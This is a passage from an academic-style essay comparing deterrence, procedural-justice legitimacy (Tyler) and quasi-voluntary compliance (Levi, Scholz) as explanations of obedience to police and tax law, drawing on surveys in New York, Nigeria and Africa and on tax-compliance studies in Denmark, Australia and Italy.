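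All the factors together, including age, sex and income, explained just 9% of the variation in compliance in 2001 and 8% in 2002. One reason may be that there was little variation to explain. The average answer in 2001 was 5.3 on a six-point scale, so most people claimed to follow these rules nearly all the time, though some presumably overstated their compliance.

The theory did better on cooperation and support for police powers, where legitimacy was clearly more important than risk, as the hit-and-run witness example would suggest. Tyler and colleagues report the same pattern in a later national survey, in which legitimacy's advantage over rewards and costs was greater for cooperation than for compliance.

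Sunshine and Tyler then examined the first step, from fair procedure to legitimacy. In 2001 the coefficient for procedural justice was .62, far above those for police performance (.20) and for fairness in the distribution of outcomes and services (.11). Perceived risk had no effect. The model explained 73% of the variation in legitimacy, which is unusually high for an opinion survey.

The correlation between procedural justice and legitimacy in the earlier survey is probably inflated because the two were measured with similar questions. To measure legitimacy, Sunshine and Tyler asked whether the police protected people's basic rights and were generally honest. To measure procedural justice, they asked whether the police respected people's rights and gave honest explanations. Respondents who answered both sets of questions alike would strengthen the correlation without providing evidence of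 cause and effect. The 2002 survey dropped some questions about feelings towards the police and asked more about the duty to obey. The coefficient for procedural justice fell to .35, and the share of variation explained fell to 33%. Procedural justice was still the strongest predictor, so the overlap does not explain the whole relationship, but the 2002 figures are a better guide to its strength.

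The middle link is harder to test in these data. Sunshine and Tyler count the felt duty to obey as part of legitimacy, so they cannot show that legitimacy produces the duty. They also acknowledge that they measured people's opinions of the police rather than what officers did, and that testing the order of cause and effect would require experiments.

The pattern was similar across ethnic groups, although African Americans gave the police lower legitimacy scores than whites did. In 2002 procedural justice predicted legitimacy among whites (.30), African Americans (.37) and Hispanics (.46). White respondents' views of legitimacy depended on how the police treated people but not significantly on how the police made decisions, while the other two groups' views depended on both. Perhaps people who rarely worry that the police will single them out can take neutral decisions for granted.

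### Tyler's case against deterrence

Tyler accepts that deterrence works, but he argues that it works less well than the public and politicians think. In his 2024 review of research on perceived risk, he concludes that people who think punishment is likely tend to break the law less, but that the effect is weak. His best-known example is a 1993 article on drug laws by the psychologist Robert MacCoun, in which people's estimates of the legal risk explained about 5% of the variation in drug use. Knowing how great a person thought the legal risk was would therefore only slightly improve a guess about how much he used drugs.

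Legitimacy does not do much better than fear by the same standard. Squaring a standardised coefficient gives a rough idea of how much variation a factor explains by itself. For legitimacy and compliance in New York, this comes to about 5% in 2001 and 2% in 2002. The comparison is crude, because the factors overlap and drug use and littering are different behaviours. Still, it would be inconsistent to dismiss fear because it explains 5% of the variation in behaviour and then recommend legitimacy because of a similar figure.

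Explained variation can also understate how much a threat matters. If everyone in a city believed that bank robbers nearly always go to prison, perceived risk would explain almost nothing about who robs banks, because it would barely vary. But the shared belief might be preventing a great many robberies. Similarly, a survey of Danes in August 1944 could hardly have predicted the rise in robbery after the Germans arrested the police. Explained variation can likewise understate the importance of legitimacy in a country where nearly everyone accepts the government.

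Tyler's practical arguments are stronger. A threat has to be credible, and the police do not have enough officers to credibly threaten punishment for illegal downloads, underage drinking and other offences that millions of people commit. They can concentrate on one place or one crime, but public attention soon moves elsewhere and officers follow it. Tyler and colleagues think these limits on resources, rather than indifference to risk, are the usual reason deterrence fails.

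He also points out that the law uses only half of the theory of rational choice, because it punishes people for disobeying but does not reward them for obeying. An employer can both punish bad work and reward good work. In a study of employees by Tyler and Steven Blader, both rewards and sanctions affected whether people followed the rules, but rewards were the main influence on how well they did their jobs. This fits the difference between compliance and cooperation in New York, since coming forward as a witness is more like doing a job well than like following a rule.

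Heavy reliance on threats may also be hard to reverse. In Tyler's account, leaders who expect too much from punishment start with sanctions, which alienate the public. When the results disappoint them, they have already lost the trust they would need for a cooperative approach, so they make the penalties harsher. Longer sentences are politically attractive because they require less spending on surveillance, even though severity is the least effective part of a threat. The argument is plausible, but the review presents it as a general pattern without tracing it in any particular city.

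Success against crime does not seem to win trust either. Tyler and colleagues note that violent crime in the United States fell by 48% after 1993, yet the share of Americans with a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the police was 52% in 1993 and 53% in 2014. Among Black Americans, the share was 34% in 1994 and 31% in 2014. These figures cannot show that performance is irrelevant, because many people may not have known that crime was falling or may not have given the police credit for it. But they suggest that a police force cannot count on good crime figures to improve its reputation.

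Tyler does not want governments to abandon threats in favor of legitimacy. He describes deterrence as a default that can secure immediate compliance even when the public distrusts the authorities, though it builds no legitimacy and so has to continue indefinitely. He once saw the two approaches as rivals because threats might weaken people's own reasons to obey. More recently, he has suggested that the police may be able to combine them by delivering sanctions through fair procedures.

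### Consent or resignation

Researchers typically measure the duty to obey by asking whether people should accept police decisions even when they think the decisions are wrong. People who obey willingly would agree, but so might people who have learned that resisting is pointless or dangerous. After studying the police in Ghana, the criminologist Justice Tankebe argued that where police abuse and corruption are common, people may obey out of what he called "dull compulsion", because they feel powerless and accept unfair conditions as impossible to change. If so, a brutal police force could score well on surveys of perceived legitimacy because people are resigned to it.

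Tankebe did not measure dull compulsion himself. Akinlabi and Murphy (2018) were the first to do so, in *Dull Compulsion or Perceived Legitimacy?* They surveyed 600 people at churches, mosques and colleges in the six state capitals of south-west Nigeria. To measure legitimacy, they asked, among other things, whether people felt a moral obligation to obey the police even when the police were doing wrong. For dull compulsion, they asked questions such as whether it was better to obey the police than argue with them, and whether arguing with an officer amounted to signing one's own death warrant.

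On a scale from 1 to 5, the average was 3.76 for dull compulsion and 2.14 for legitimacy. The correlation between the two was almost zero (.008), which gives Tyler some support. If resigned or frightened people tended to express a duty to obey, the two scores should have risen together. These respondents seem to have distinguished having no choice but to obey from having a moral duty to obey, probably partly because one question explicitly mentioned a moral obligation. Vaguer questions, such as whether one "should" do as the police say, may still capture both.

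In the rest of Akinlabi and Murphy's results, neither legitimacy nor dull compulsion predicted compliance with the law once they controlled for other factors. The best predictor was personal experience of police abuse. They suggest that people who had suffered abuse obeyed because they feared more of it.

The survey questions cast serious doubt on that interpretation. Akinlabi and Murphy treat a high score as high compliance, but the questions they print are about buying stolen goods, using banned drugs, driving under the influence and forging documents. If agreeing raised a person's score, then people who reported more abuse broke the law more, but so did people who thought the police fair and effective, so this reading is puzzling too. Either way, the study found that neither legitimacy nor dull compulsion made a difference.

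The questions about dull compulsion also come closer to measuring fear than resignation. A man who keeps quiet because he thinks an argument with the police could get him killed has weighed the consequences, so he is deterred, even though the threat is illegal. Tankebe's powerless citizen may never consider resisting. Akinlabi and Murphy accept that their scale may not have captured dull compulsion. Akinlabi's later book, *Police-Citizen Relations in Nigeria*, reports that police effectiveness and dull compulsion explained Nigerians' cooperation with the police better than legitimacy did. That is harder for Tyler to explain, since his theory does best in America at explaining cooperation.

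### Duty and shared values

Researchers also disagree about what legitimacy includes. *Mechanisms of Legal Effect* (Tyler and Mentovich, 2023), a recent restatement of the theory, defines it as a sense of obligation together with trust and confidence in legal authorities. The social scientist Jonathan Jackson thinks these parts may affect behaviour in different ways. His *On the Dual Motivational Force of Legitimate Authority* (2015) separates the duty to obey from moral alignment, the belief that the police are just and share one's sense of right and wrong. Many earlier studies combined the two in one score and attributed the whole effect to duty.

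The distinction affects the results. Jackson cites an American study in which trust in the police predicted compliance but the felt obligation to obey them did not. In a British study, both moral alignment with the police and a duty to obey the law predicted compliance. Jackson used data from a trial of traffic stops in Scotland to examine how drivers' opinions of their treatment by officers related to their willingness to obey traffic laws in future. He found a path through the duty to obey, as Tyler's theory predicts, but the most important path ran through moral alignment. Drivers who felt that the officers had been fair were more likely to think that the police had good values and were right to enforce road safety, and therefore more likely to think that breaking traffic laws was wrong. Although the data come from a randomised trial, this analysis compares drivers' answers with one another,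 so it has the same weakness as an ordinary survey.

If Jackson is right, fair treatment may increase compliance partly by persuading people that the rules are good. That is still useful to a government, but less so than the general duty to obey that Tyler describes, because agreement with one rule does not extend to others. The evidence for such a duty is also less consistent. The Dutch survey on social distancing had similar results.

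Tankebe, partly in work with the criminologist Anthony Bottoms, proposes a more radical change. Tankebe (2013), in *Viewing Things Differently*, examines the idea that police legitimacy consists of procedural fairness, distributive fairness, lawfulness and effectiveness, and treats the feeling of obligation as separate. On this view, fair procedures are part of legitimacy, so it makes no sense to ask whether they cause it. The coefficients in New York would then be large almost by definition, and the real question would be whether people who judge the police to be fair, lawful and effective go on to obey and help them.

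This proposal usefully separates a person's opinion of the police from her willingness to submit to them, which might come from fear. But it puts very different things under one name. Someone can think a police force is effective and still deny that it has any right to give orders, as people under a competent dictatorship may do. For Weber, effectiveness would be a possible reason for believing in an authority's right to command, not part of that belief. *Public Perceptions of the Legitimacy of the Law and Legal Authorities*, a Caribbean study, notes that scholars have not reached a clear consensus on what legitimacy is. Until they do, a finding that "legitimacy predicts compliance" means little unless readers know which questions were used to measure legitimacy.

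### Outside stable democracies

Hamilton admired Tyler's book but suspected that its theory might hold only in politically and economically stable modern democracies. Tyler himself had noted that revolutionary leaders talk mostly about who gets what rather than about procedures, which would be strange if procedures mattered most. Hamilton suggested that people may care about fair procedures only while their basic needs are met, and that a government may not gain much time by letting citizens who are short of food complain about it.

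The Nigerian survey supports her doubt. Procedural justice had no relation to perceived legitimacy (a coefficient of .00), while police effectiveness had a small one (.12). Akinlabi and Murphy explain that crime was rising, and ask what use people would have for police who treated them fairly but could not protect them. But effectiveness was not a good explanation either, since all their factors together explained only 6% of the variation in legitimacy, compared with 33% in the weaker of the New York surveys. The survey also used a convenience sample in which almost nine in ten people had been to university, which is not a sound basis for generalising to Nigeria as a whole.

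*Legitimacy versus morality* (2019) tested an extended version of Tyler's model on 1,000 drivers in Shanghai, who answered an online questionnaire about public disturbance, traffic offences, illegal downloads and distracted driving. For all four kinds of law, whether people thought an act was morally wrong influenced whether they complied. Morality had also been the strongest motive in Chicago, under a different political system.

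Tyler can reply that the psychology was much the same among white, Black and Hispanic New Yorkers, who have very different experiences of the police. But they all lived in the same rich city and could complain, vote or sue. Hamilton's condition also combines several things that do not always occur together. China is stable but not democratic, while Nigeria has held elections since 1999 but still has a police force that survey respondents saw as corrupt and predatory. Fair procedure may depend less on democracy than on a police force that people already expect to protect them.

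## Quasi-voluntary compliance

A taxpayer may believe that the tax office treats her fairly and is entitled to her money, and still feel like a fool for paying if she learns that most of her neighbours do not. Margaret Levi made this reaction central to her theory of quasi-voluntary compliance, which she developed in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), a study of taxation from the Roman Republic to modern Australia. In this theory, people's willingness to comply depends on how both the government and other citizens behave, and those who refuse still face penalties.

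### The ruler's problem

As Yücedoğru and Akçaoğlu (2022) explain in *Hükmetmek ve Gelir Üzerine*, a Turkish review of the book, Levi begins by assuming that the rulers who collect taxes always want more revenue, whether for themselves or for some social ideal. She calls such rule "predatory", meaning that rulers work out how to raise as much as they can within three limits, not that every ruler exploits his subjects.

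Bargaining power limits how much a ruler can tax. A king who needs his landowners' soldiers cannot tax them as he likes. A second limit is transaction costs, the expense of negotiating a tax, finding out what people owe and collecting it. The third is the ruler's discount rate, which is how much less he values future revenue than revenue now. A king who expects to lose his throne next year has little reason to leave farmers enough grain to sow.

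The Roman Republic saved on transaction costs by tax farming. According to the Johan Skytte Prize's *Why die for the state?* (2019), an essay on Levi's work, private contractors borrowed to pay the state in advance, then collected the taxes from the provinces and kept some of the money. Rome got its revenue early and needed fewer officials, but the contractors had a strong incentive to take as much as they could from the provincials.

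Collecting taxes by force alone makes transaction costs very high. The government has to discover what each person earns, seize property from those who refuse to pay, and employ officials to do both. It also has to watch the officials, because taxpayers who owe a lot can offer them large bribes. Levi, Sacks and Tyler (2009), in *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs*, argue that governments that rule mainly by coercion spend enormous resources on surveillance and punishment, and that willing obedience reduces this expense. They did not measure the saving. Rulers who want taxpayers to pay willingly must provide what they promised and may have to share power with a parliament. In Levi's theory, rulers accept these terms when they expect more revenue in the long run.

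### Why willing taxpayers still need penalties

Taxpayers have a problem of their own, which the political scientist John Scholz sets out in *Contractual Compliance and the Federal Income Tax System* (2003). Suppose everyone owes the same tax, *t*, and gets the same value, *g*, from public services. If *p* is the expected penalty for evasion, and we ignore the cost of enforcement, then:

payoff from paying = g − t

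payoff from evading = g − p

The value of public services depends on how many people pay, but in a country of millions, one person's payment makes no noticeable difference. If services are worth 100 to each person when everyone pays, the tax is 20 and there are no penalties, a taxpayer ends up with 80 and an evader with 100. If only half the population pays and services are worth 50, the taxpayer ends up with 30 and the evader with 50. Evading leaves a person 20 better off in both cases, but if everyone evades, there are no services.

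The deterrence solution is to raise the expected penalty above the tax for everybody. Levi thinks many people will pay the tax without this if others do too and the government spends the money as promised. But they refuse to pay for services that evaders get for nothing. Penalties can therefore affect people who never think of cheating, by assuring them that cheats will be punished. Scholz believes that where most people pay, this assurance matters more to the average taxpayer than fear of an audit.

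Scholz reports that Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War, thought 5% of businesses would comply whatever his agency did and about 10% would not comply despite its best efforts. He thought the rest would comply only if the agency seriously tried to catch and punish that 10%. These figures were Bowles's impressions, not measurements, but they illustrate the assurance argument well.

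An invented example shows how much assurance could matter. Of a country's 100 taxpayers, 40 are trusting and pay as long as the state keeps its word. Another 40 are conditional and pay if they see at least 60 others paying. The remaining 20 are reluctant and pay only under threat.

| Stage | Trusting taxpayers who pay | Conditional taxpayers who pay | Reluctant taxpayers who pay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
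| No enforcement | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| The state threatens the reluctant | 40 | 0 | 20 | 60 |
| Conditional taxpayers see 60 others paying | 40 | 40 | 20 | 100 |
| The state breaks its word | 0 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Conditional taxpayers see only 59 others paying | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

By threatening 20 people, the state gains 60 taxpayers. Counting only the money from the reluctant would miss two-thirds of the benefit. After the broken promise, the threat is as strong as before, but only the people it frightens still pay. To restore full payment by force, the state would have to threaten 60 people instead of 20, because it would also need to frighten the formerly trusting taxpayers into paying before the conditional ones would pay again.

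The collapse depends on the exact threshold and the starting point. If conditional taxpayers needed to see only 55 others paying, the 59 would be enough and the number paying would stop falling at 60. If all the trusting and conditional taxpayers were already paying, each conditional taxpayer would see 79 others paying and would continue even without enforcement. The same people can therefore settle at 40 or 80 payers, depending on what they expect of one another. This may be one reason why, according to Yücedoğru and Akçaoğlu, Levi thinks quasi-voluntary compliance is extremely hard to rebuild and that doing so often takes a war, revolution or other crisis.

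### Taxes in England, Australia and Italy

Levi compares England and France in the Middle Ages and the Renaissance. She concludes that English monarchs taxed more effectively than French monarchs, despite having less power over their subjects, because they had to deal with Parliament. Parliament made negotiation easier, since a king could strike one bargain with an assembly instead of many with separate towns and lords. It also made compliance more likely. Parliament could refuse a king who had broken his last promise, and a landowner who knew that other landowners' representatives had agreed to a tax had some reason to expect those landowners to pay it. French monarchs had no comparable way of winning consent.

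The comparison is suggestive, but England was also smaller and easier to administer, and two countries are too few to isolate the effect of a parliament. The later history of British taxation also fits the theory. Levi and colleagues report that Britain's first income tax became possible only once people were convinced that the money would go to the public treasury rather than private pockets.

In Australia, the main problem was tax avoidance by other taxpayers. The Australian Institute of Criminology (2020) reports that avoidance schemes were not widespread until the late 1960s and early 1970s, when very restrictive interpretations of tax law encouraged them. The most notorious were the "bottom of the harbour" schemes, which The Tax Institute's *Tax Reform History* places in the 1970s. Promoters stripped a company of its assets before it paid its tax, which left the tax office with an empty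 shell to pursue. The office was already stretched. *Chapter seven* (2010) of the Australian Taxation Office's official history reports that the number of income tax returns grew by 24% over the decade while the office's staff grew by 13%, mostly before the government imposed strict staff ceilings.

Newspapers widely reported the fall in tax payments. Ordinary workers, whose employers deducted tax from their wages, protested against a system that made evasion easy for the well off. According to Scholz's summary of Levi's account, parliament then closed the main loopholes, and a reorganised tax office greatly expanded enforcement against the people who had used them. This increased the threat to cheats, but Levi thought its critical purpose was to assure average taxpayers that everyone would have to pay a fair share.

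Deterrence can explain much of this. The courts had made avoidance safe, so more people avoided tax, and the government responded by making it risky again. Deterrence explains the workers' anger less well, since their chance of punishment had not changed. But most workers could not easily stop paying, because their tax came out of their wages. They could at most claim doubtful deductions or take undeclared extra work. The case is therefore better evidence that people resent paying for cheats than that they stop paying when others cheat.

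Distrust may last much longer where a state seems unfair from the start. D'Attoma (2018), in *Explaining Italian Tax Compliance*, traces Italy's high rate of tax evasion partly to unification in the 19th century. The South produced 27% of national income but paid 32% of the taxes, while the North produced 48% and paid 40%. Most spending on schools and railways went to the North. D'Attoma argues that southerners came to distrust the new state and became less willing to pay, which helped keep the government weak and gave them more reason to distrust it. He also attributes evasion to Italy's many small businesses and self-employed people, whose incomes are hard to check. They would have this opportunity to evade taxes even if Italians trusted their government completely.

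### Consent to military service

Military service demands more of citizens than taxation does, because they may die in a war. In *Consent, Dissent, and Patriotism* (1997), Levi asked why citizens of democracies sometimes accept military service and sometimes resist it. She answered that they give "contingent consent", which depends on whether the government and other citizens seem to be behaving fairly. She tends to use this term where the government asks for volunteers, and "quasi-voluntary compliance" where the law requires people to act.

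Levi's clearest contrast comes from Canada. In the world wars, English-speaking Canadians volunteered in high numbers while French-speaking Canadians resisted. In *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs*, Levi (2019) explains that French speakers thought the federal government had broken its promises of bilingual education and respect for their language. They also feared, with good reason, that officers would give orders only in English, which some French speakers did not speak. And they believed the constitution allowed conscription only if an enemy invaded Canada.

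Since both groups lived under the same government and faced the same enemy, the comparison is better than one between countries. Fear of punishment cannot explain a difference in volunteering, but attachment to Britain might, because many English-speaking Canadians had family ties there. Nearness to the enemy seems to have mattered in France, where the state found it easier to persuade young men in regions bordering Germany to serve. In *The Democratization of Compliance*, the book's concluding chapter, Levi concludes only that the model survives a test of plausibility.

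Levi's history of exemptions from conscription, *The Price of Citizenship* (1997), is about whether other people do their share. During the American Civil War, a conscript could buy his way out for 300 dollars, and people complained in a popular song that only men without rich parents had to go. Elsewhere, too, men could pay the government a fee or hire a substitute. Levi examines how these arrangements disappeared. Over the 19th century, states became better at forcing men into the army, but more of those men could also vote, so governments had to appease them. If only coercive power had mattered, stronger states would have had less reason to abolish a privilege that suited the rich.

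### What makes people accept an authority

In a 2009 article, Levi, Audrey Sacks and Tom Tyler combine Levi's theory with Tyler's. They propose that people feel obliged to obey a government that is trustworthy and follows fair procedures, and that this sense of obligation leads them to comply. A trustworthy government has well-intentioned or properly constrained leaders, competent and honest officials, and services that work.

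The three researchers used interviews from 2005 with 23,151 people in 18 African countries. They had no measure of leaders' intentions. They measured competence by whether people thought officials were honest and the state would punish both ordinary offenders and top officials. They measured fairness by whether people thought the government treated citizens, and members of their own ethnic group, fairly. They measured performance by whether the household had always had enough food in the past year. The table shows the rise, from the least to the most favourable answers, in the chance that a person accepted an authority's right to make people obey.

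| Authority | Competence | Fair treatment | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax department | 16 points | 11 points | 2.9 points |
| Police | 16 points | 7.9 points | 0.6 points |
| Courts | 20 points | 6.2 points | 2.4 points |

Levi and colleagues conclude that competence is the most important factor. Their comparison favours competence, though, because the competence score combines three answers, the fairness score two and the performance score only one. For the tax department, each answer about fairness counted for about as much as each answer about competence, though competence had a clearer lead for the courts. The single performance answer, about hunger, is also a poor measure of government performance, since a bad harvest can cause hunger.

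People who expected the state to punish a top official for evading tax were more likely to accept the tax department's authority, which supports the assurance argument. Deterrence does not explain this well, because an ordinary citizen has no reason to fear punishment that falls on a top official. The association could still reflect a generally good opinion of the government, which would make people answer all the questions favourably.

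The survey also did not record whether anyone paid. Levi acknowledges this and adds that people judge a government partly by what they expect from it. She cites research in which badly served rural populations often trusted the government more than people with fairly decent services did. A state may therefore improve its services and still lose trust if expectations rise faster.

When rubbish lay uncollected and sewage pipes burst in Nairobi, an association in the wealthy suburb of Karen-Langata tried to hold the city council to its side of the tax bargain. It sued the council for failing to show how it spent residents' money. The High Court made the council set up a joint fund with the suburb and collect local rates there only through that fund. Poorer taxpayers would have found it harder to go to court.

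### Scholz's tests

Scholz extended Levi's theory to the American income tax. He calls citizens "adaptive contractarians", meaning that they meet their obligations as long as the state and other citizens meet theirs, and adjust their attitudes with experience. In *Trust and Taxpaying* (1998), he and Mark Lubell tested this on 299 middle- and upper-income taxpayers, using survey answers and tax return data. Scholz and Lubell found that trust in government and trust in other citizens each made compliance more likely, even after they controlled for a sense of duty and fear of getting caught.

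This is stronger evidence than the African survey because it does not rely only on self-reports. Causation could still run the other way, since people who cheat may tell themselves that everyone else does too. Scholz and Lubell used a statistical correction for this, but no correction can replace an experiment that changes trust directly. Modern tax experiments have tried something similar by sending letters to taxpayers.

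A laboratory game shows how people might keep track of others without much thought. Scholz describes an experiment in which he and Lubell had each participant play repeatedly with seven computer strategies. Cooperating earned a participant more only if the others responded to it. Participants who started by cooperating kept doing so with partners who would have cooperated anyway, although they could have earned more by defecting. Those who started by defecting often continued even when cooperating would have led the others to cooperate. Participants seemed to reconsider only when something surprised them.

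If taxpayers behave like this, compliance has some inertia, and Scholz thinks a tax system needs a certain amount of it. If people stopped paying at the first unpopular decision, the system would collapse before the government could correct its mistake, but if they reacted very slowly, the government could exploit them for years. He admits that researchers do not know how quickly a sense of obligation responds to good or bad experiences.

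Scholz also thinks his theory explains why Congress pays for relatively few audits, although he cites estimates that each extra dollar spent on them would bring in ten to twelve. This explanation is less convincing. If audits also reassure honest taxpayers, they are worth more than the money they collect, and Congress should want more of them. Scholz answers that too much coercion would seem unfair and weaken people's sense of obligation. But members of Congress may limit audits simply because they know voters dislike them.

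### Fear, duty and self-interest

The three theories differ most clearly about what a person does when other people's behaviour changes but her own treatment does not. Suppose the tax office catches many evaders among large companies, while a nurse's own chance of an audit stays the same. Deterrence theory predicts no change in her behaviour unless the news makes her overestimate her own risk. Levi predicts that she will be more willing to pay. If the nurse instead learns that half the country is cheating, the duty Tyler describes should keep her paying, at least while the tax office treats her fairly. She may stop if her consent is contingent on others paying.

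Levi's 2019 chapter distinguishes three kinds of taxpayer. Someone who thinks the government neither trustworthy nor legitimate will comply only under coercion. Someone who thinks it trustworthy will comply if it makes free riders comply too. Someone who thinks it both trustworthy and legitimate will comply without coercion or any assurance about others, much like Tyler's law-abiding citizen. Levi says that she had earlier paid too little attention to the principles by which governments justify their power, and that good services alone do not make a government legitimate.

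Scholz and Tyler also explain the value of fair procedures differently. For Tyler, people take respectful treatment as a sign that they are full members of society. Scholz argues that hardly anyone can work out whether taxes are worth what they cost, so people use fair treatment as evidence that the institution will serve them well in the long run.

The arithmetic of free riding is a good reason to doubt that the theory reduces to self-interest, even though it describes people who pay for services, insist that others pay too, and withdraw if the deal turns bad. Evading left a person 20 better off however many others paid, so a purely selfish taxpayer would not start paying because his neighbours did. Levi makes the same point about war, where no share of a collective benefit could be worth a soldier's life to him. Something else must persuade him to serve, and in her theory it is a norm of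 fairness, which he applies to the government and to other citizens.

Self-interest might explain tax compliance if people pay today so that others will pay tomorrow. That could work in a village, where everyone would notice a neighbour who stopped contributing. But the political theorist Russell Hardin objected that no rational citizen could believe that his own tax return influences millions of strangers. Hardin also found it hard to convince his students that it doesn't, so people may well act on this belief even though it is false.

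The objection is stronger against the taxpayers' own account of their motives. "I would pay if others did" is a principle of fairness, but it is also an excuse for someone who never meant to pay, and a survey cannot easily distinguish the two. A better test would be to show such people convincing evidence that others are paying and see whether they pay.

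## How much obedience fear explains

Taxation is a convenient test of how much obedience fear explains, because what a person owes and what she pays are both sums of money. Given how rarely tax offices audit people, the deterrence view predicts that almost everyone will cheat, yet in rich countries most people pay most of their tax. Either they face a bigger threat than audit rates suggest, or something other than fear makes them pay.

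### The 50% threshold

Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied Becker's approach to income tax in 1972. In their model, a taxpayer knows her income but the tax office does not, and she chooses how much of it to declare. Sandmo later compared this, in *An Evasive Topic*, to choosing between a safe investment and a risky one. Declaring income is safe because she knows what tax she will pay on it, while hiding income is a gamble that pays off if nobody checks.

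Suppose she earns £1,000 and the tax rate is 30%. Hiding £100 saves her £30 if there is no audit. If auditors find the money, she pays the £30 she owed plus a penalty of another £30, which leaves her £30 worse off than if she had been honest. Since she can win or lose the same amount, the odds favour her whenever the chance of detection is below 50%. More generally, hiding some income pays when:

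t > p × θ

Here t is the tax rate, p is the chance of detection, and θ is the total rate she pays on hidden income if caught, in this case 60%. Sandmo puts realistic audit rates well below 10%. Even at 10%, her expected gain from hiding £100 is 0.9 × £30 − 0.1 × £30 = £24.

Most people dislike risk, but in this model that affects only how much they hide, not whether they hide anything. Someone who conceals £1 is betting 30p at excellent odds, and even a cautious person should take that bet. Ordinary caution does not limit the amount much either. Economists often assume that an extra pound is worth half as much to a person who is twice as rich. A taxpayer who fits this assumption would hide about £467 of her £1,000 if the chance of detection were 40%, and all of it if the chance were below about 29%.

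Sandmo discusses several reasons why people might be more honest than this. They may overestimate the risk, and there is survey evidence that they do. They may fear disgrace if they are caught, which makes detection more costly in the same way that lost customers did for the builder who dumped rubbish. Or they may have a bad conscience about cheating even if nobody finds out. Sandmo adds conscience to the model as a kind of extra tax on evasion:

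t > p × θ + cost to her conscience of each pound hidden

With a 5% chance of detection, a taxpayer faces an expected cost of 3p for each pound she hides but saves 30p in tax. To stay honest, she would have to value a clear conscience at 27p or more per pound. But an economist can always choose a value for conscience that fits the honesty he observes, so adding it to the formula doesn't explain her honesty unless someone measures conscience separately.

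Exaggerated fear is easier to study, because an audit gives people a chance to learn what auditors can discover. *Voluntary Tax Compliance*, a chapter in the recent book *Can the Public Be Trusted?*, describes a study of self-employed Americans. Those whom auditors caught underpaying reported 64% more income the following year and 44% more after three years. Those whose returns passed the audit reported 15% less the following year and 21% less after three years. Some of the second group may have learned that auditors miss things. Others may have resented the suspicion, or had an unusually good year that attracted the audit and then a more normal one. The rise among those who were caught is easier to interpret, and it suggests that fear has a large effect on people who have the opportunity to cheat and a recent reason to worry.

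### Income that employers and banks report

Most employees do not have that opportunity. In most Western countries, employers tell the tax office what they pay each worker, which is known as third-party reporting. Banks and large companies often do the same for interest and dividends. An employee who leaves her salary off her tax return will almost certainly be caught, so her p is close to 1, whatever the audit rate. In the example above, she would expect to pay 60 pence on each pound hidden to save 30 pence. Sandmo thinks this could explain much of the gap between the model's prediction and the honesty of most taxpayers.

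The best evidence comes from Denmark. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, analysed an experiment with more than 40,000 taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups. The audits uncovered almost no evasion of tax on income reported by third parties such as employers and banks, but a great deal on income that only the taxpayer had reported. Total evasion was modest because third parties report most Danish income. Past audits and threatening letters led people to declare more of their self-reported income, but made no difference to the income they declared that third parties had already reported.

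Duty alone doesn't easily explain this. A person who thinks the state has a right to her taxes should declare the money from a weekend job as readily as her salary. Religious commitment doesn't seem to explain much either. After accounting for third-party reporting, Kleven and colleagues found that members of the Danish church were no more honest than other people. The comparison between the two kinds of income is imperfect, because people who choose self-employment may differ from those who choose a salaried job, and a sole trader's accounts leave more room for honest mistakes. The effect of the threatening letters is better established because the recipients were chosen at random.

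Much of this compliance may not be obedience. If an employer only reports a salary, the employee can still lie about it, and fear of near-certain detection is a good explanation of why she doesn't. If the employer also deducts the tax before paying her, as happened with the Australian workers who resented tax avoidance, she has nothing to decide, and the treasury gets the tax whether she is frightened, dutiful or indifferent.

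The legal scholar Wei Cui thinks economists have greatly overstated the importance of third-party reporting. In *Taxation without Information*, Cui (2017) points out that governments rely on it mainly for taxes on wages and investment income. Companies calculate their corporation tax from their own accounts, and they work out the value-added tax they owe without sending the government a record of each sale. In the United States, corporate, sales and property taxes raised about 36% of government revenue in the mid-2010s without third-party reports.

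Cui's more important objection is that the employer's honesty needs explaining. An employer and a worker could agree to report a lower wage and share the tax they save. The usual answer is that their interests conflict, because a company can deduct wages and so wants to report them in full. This is true only if the company's tax rate is high enough. Cui cites an estimate that American corporations in 1982 paid an average effective rate of 13.1%, although the official rate was 46%. If a company paying 13% hides $100 of wages, it loses a deduction worth $13. A worker who pays 30% saves $30, so they have $17 to divide between them. If both paid 30%, they would gain nothing by colluding, but the government would also gain nothing from their honesty, because the worker's tax would only replace what the company had deducted.

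Such collusion is common in developing countries, and many American households do not pay the tax due on their nannies' wages. Employers face penalties for false reports, but Cui sees no sign that tax offices audit these reports more often than anything else. The original puzzle about employees therefore applies to firms instead.

In defense of the deterrence view, Kleven, Claus Kreiner and Emmanuel Saez argue that a firm's risk of being caught rises with its size. A family restaurant can pay its two waiters partly in cash, but a company with 5,000 staff would need a second set of accounts and the silence of everyone who knew about them. The Danish data fit this argument, since evasion varied with firm size even after the researchers allowed for third-party reporting. Cui suggests instead that large firms may comply with tax law for whatever reason they comply with law in general, and that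 researchers may credit third-party reports because large firms file most of them. He notes that no study has measured the effect of reporting among firms of the same size. He prefers to treat firms as places where people cooperate under the rule of law, and observes that governments regulated workplaces well before they required firms to report what they paid people.

Cui is right that the Danish experiment does not explain why firms are honest. But it does show that no special motive is needed to explain why millions of employees comply, and firms are easier to deter than individuals because they have assets, records and many potential witnesses. Cui's alternative is also less developed than the theory he criticises. He says that firms obey tax law because they generally obey the law, but this does not explain whether their managers do so out of duty, habit or fear of prosecution.

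### A tax that nobody enforced

The other explanation for high compliance is tax morale, meaning motives for paying other than the expected penalty, such as duty, guilt and reciprocity. These motives are hard to measure in an ordinary tax system because they operate alongside the threat of an audit, but a small tax in Bavaria came without that threat.

Germans baptised as Protestants belong to the church by default. In one large urban area, adult members were legally required to pay a local church tax of between €5 and €100 a year, depending on their income. The church asked members to work out what they owed and transfer the money. It had the right to check their payments against state tax records, which would have exposed every underpayment, but it had never done so. Dwenger, Kleven and colleagues (2016), in *Extrinsic and intrinsic motivations for tax compliance*, obtained those records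 and could compare what each member paid with what they owed.

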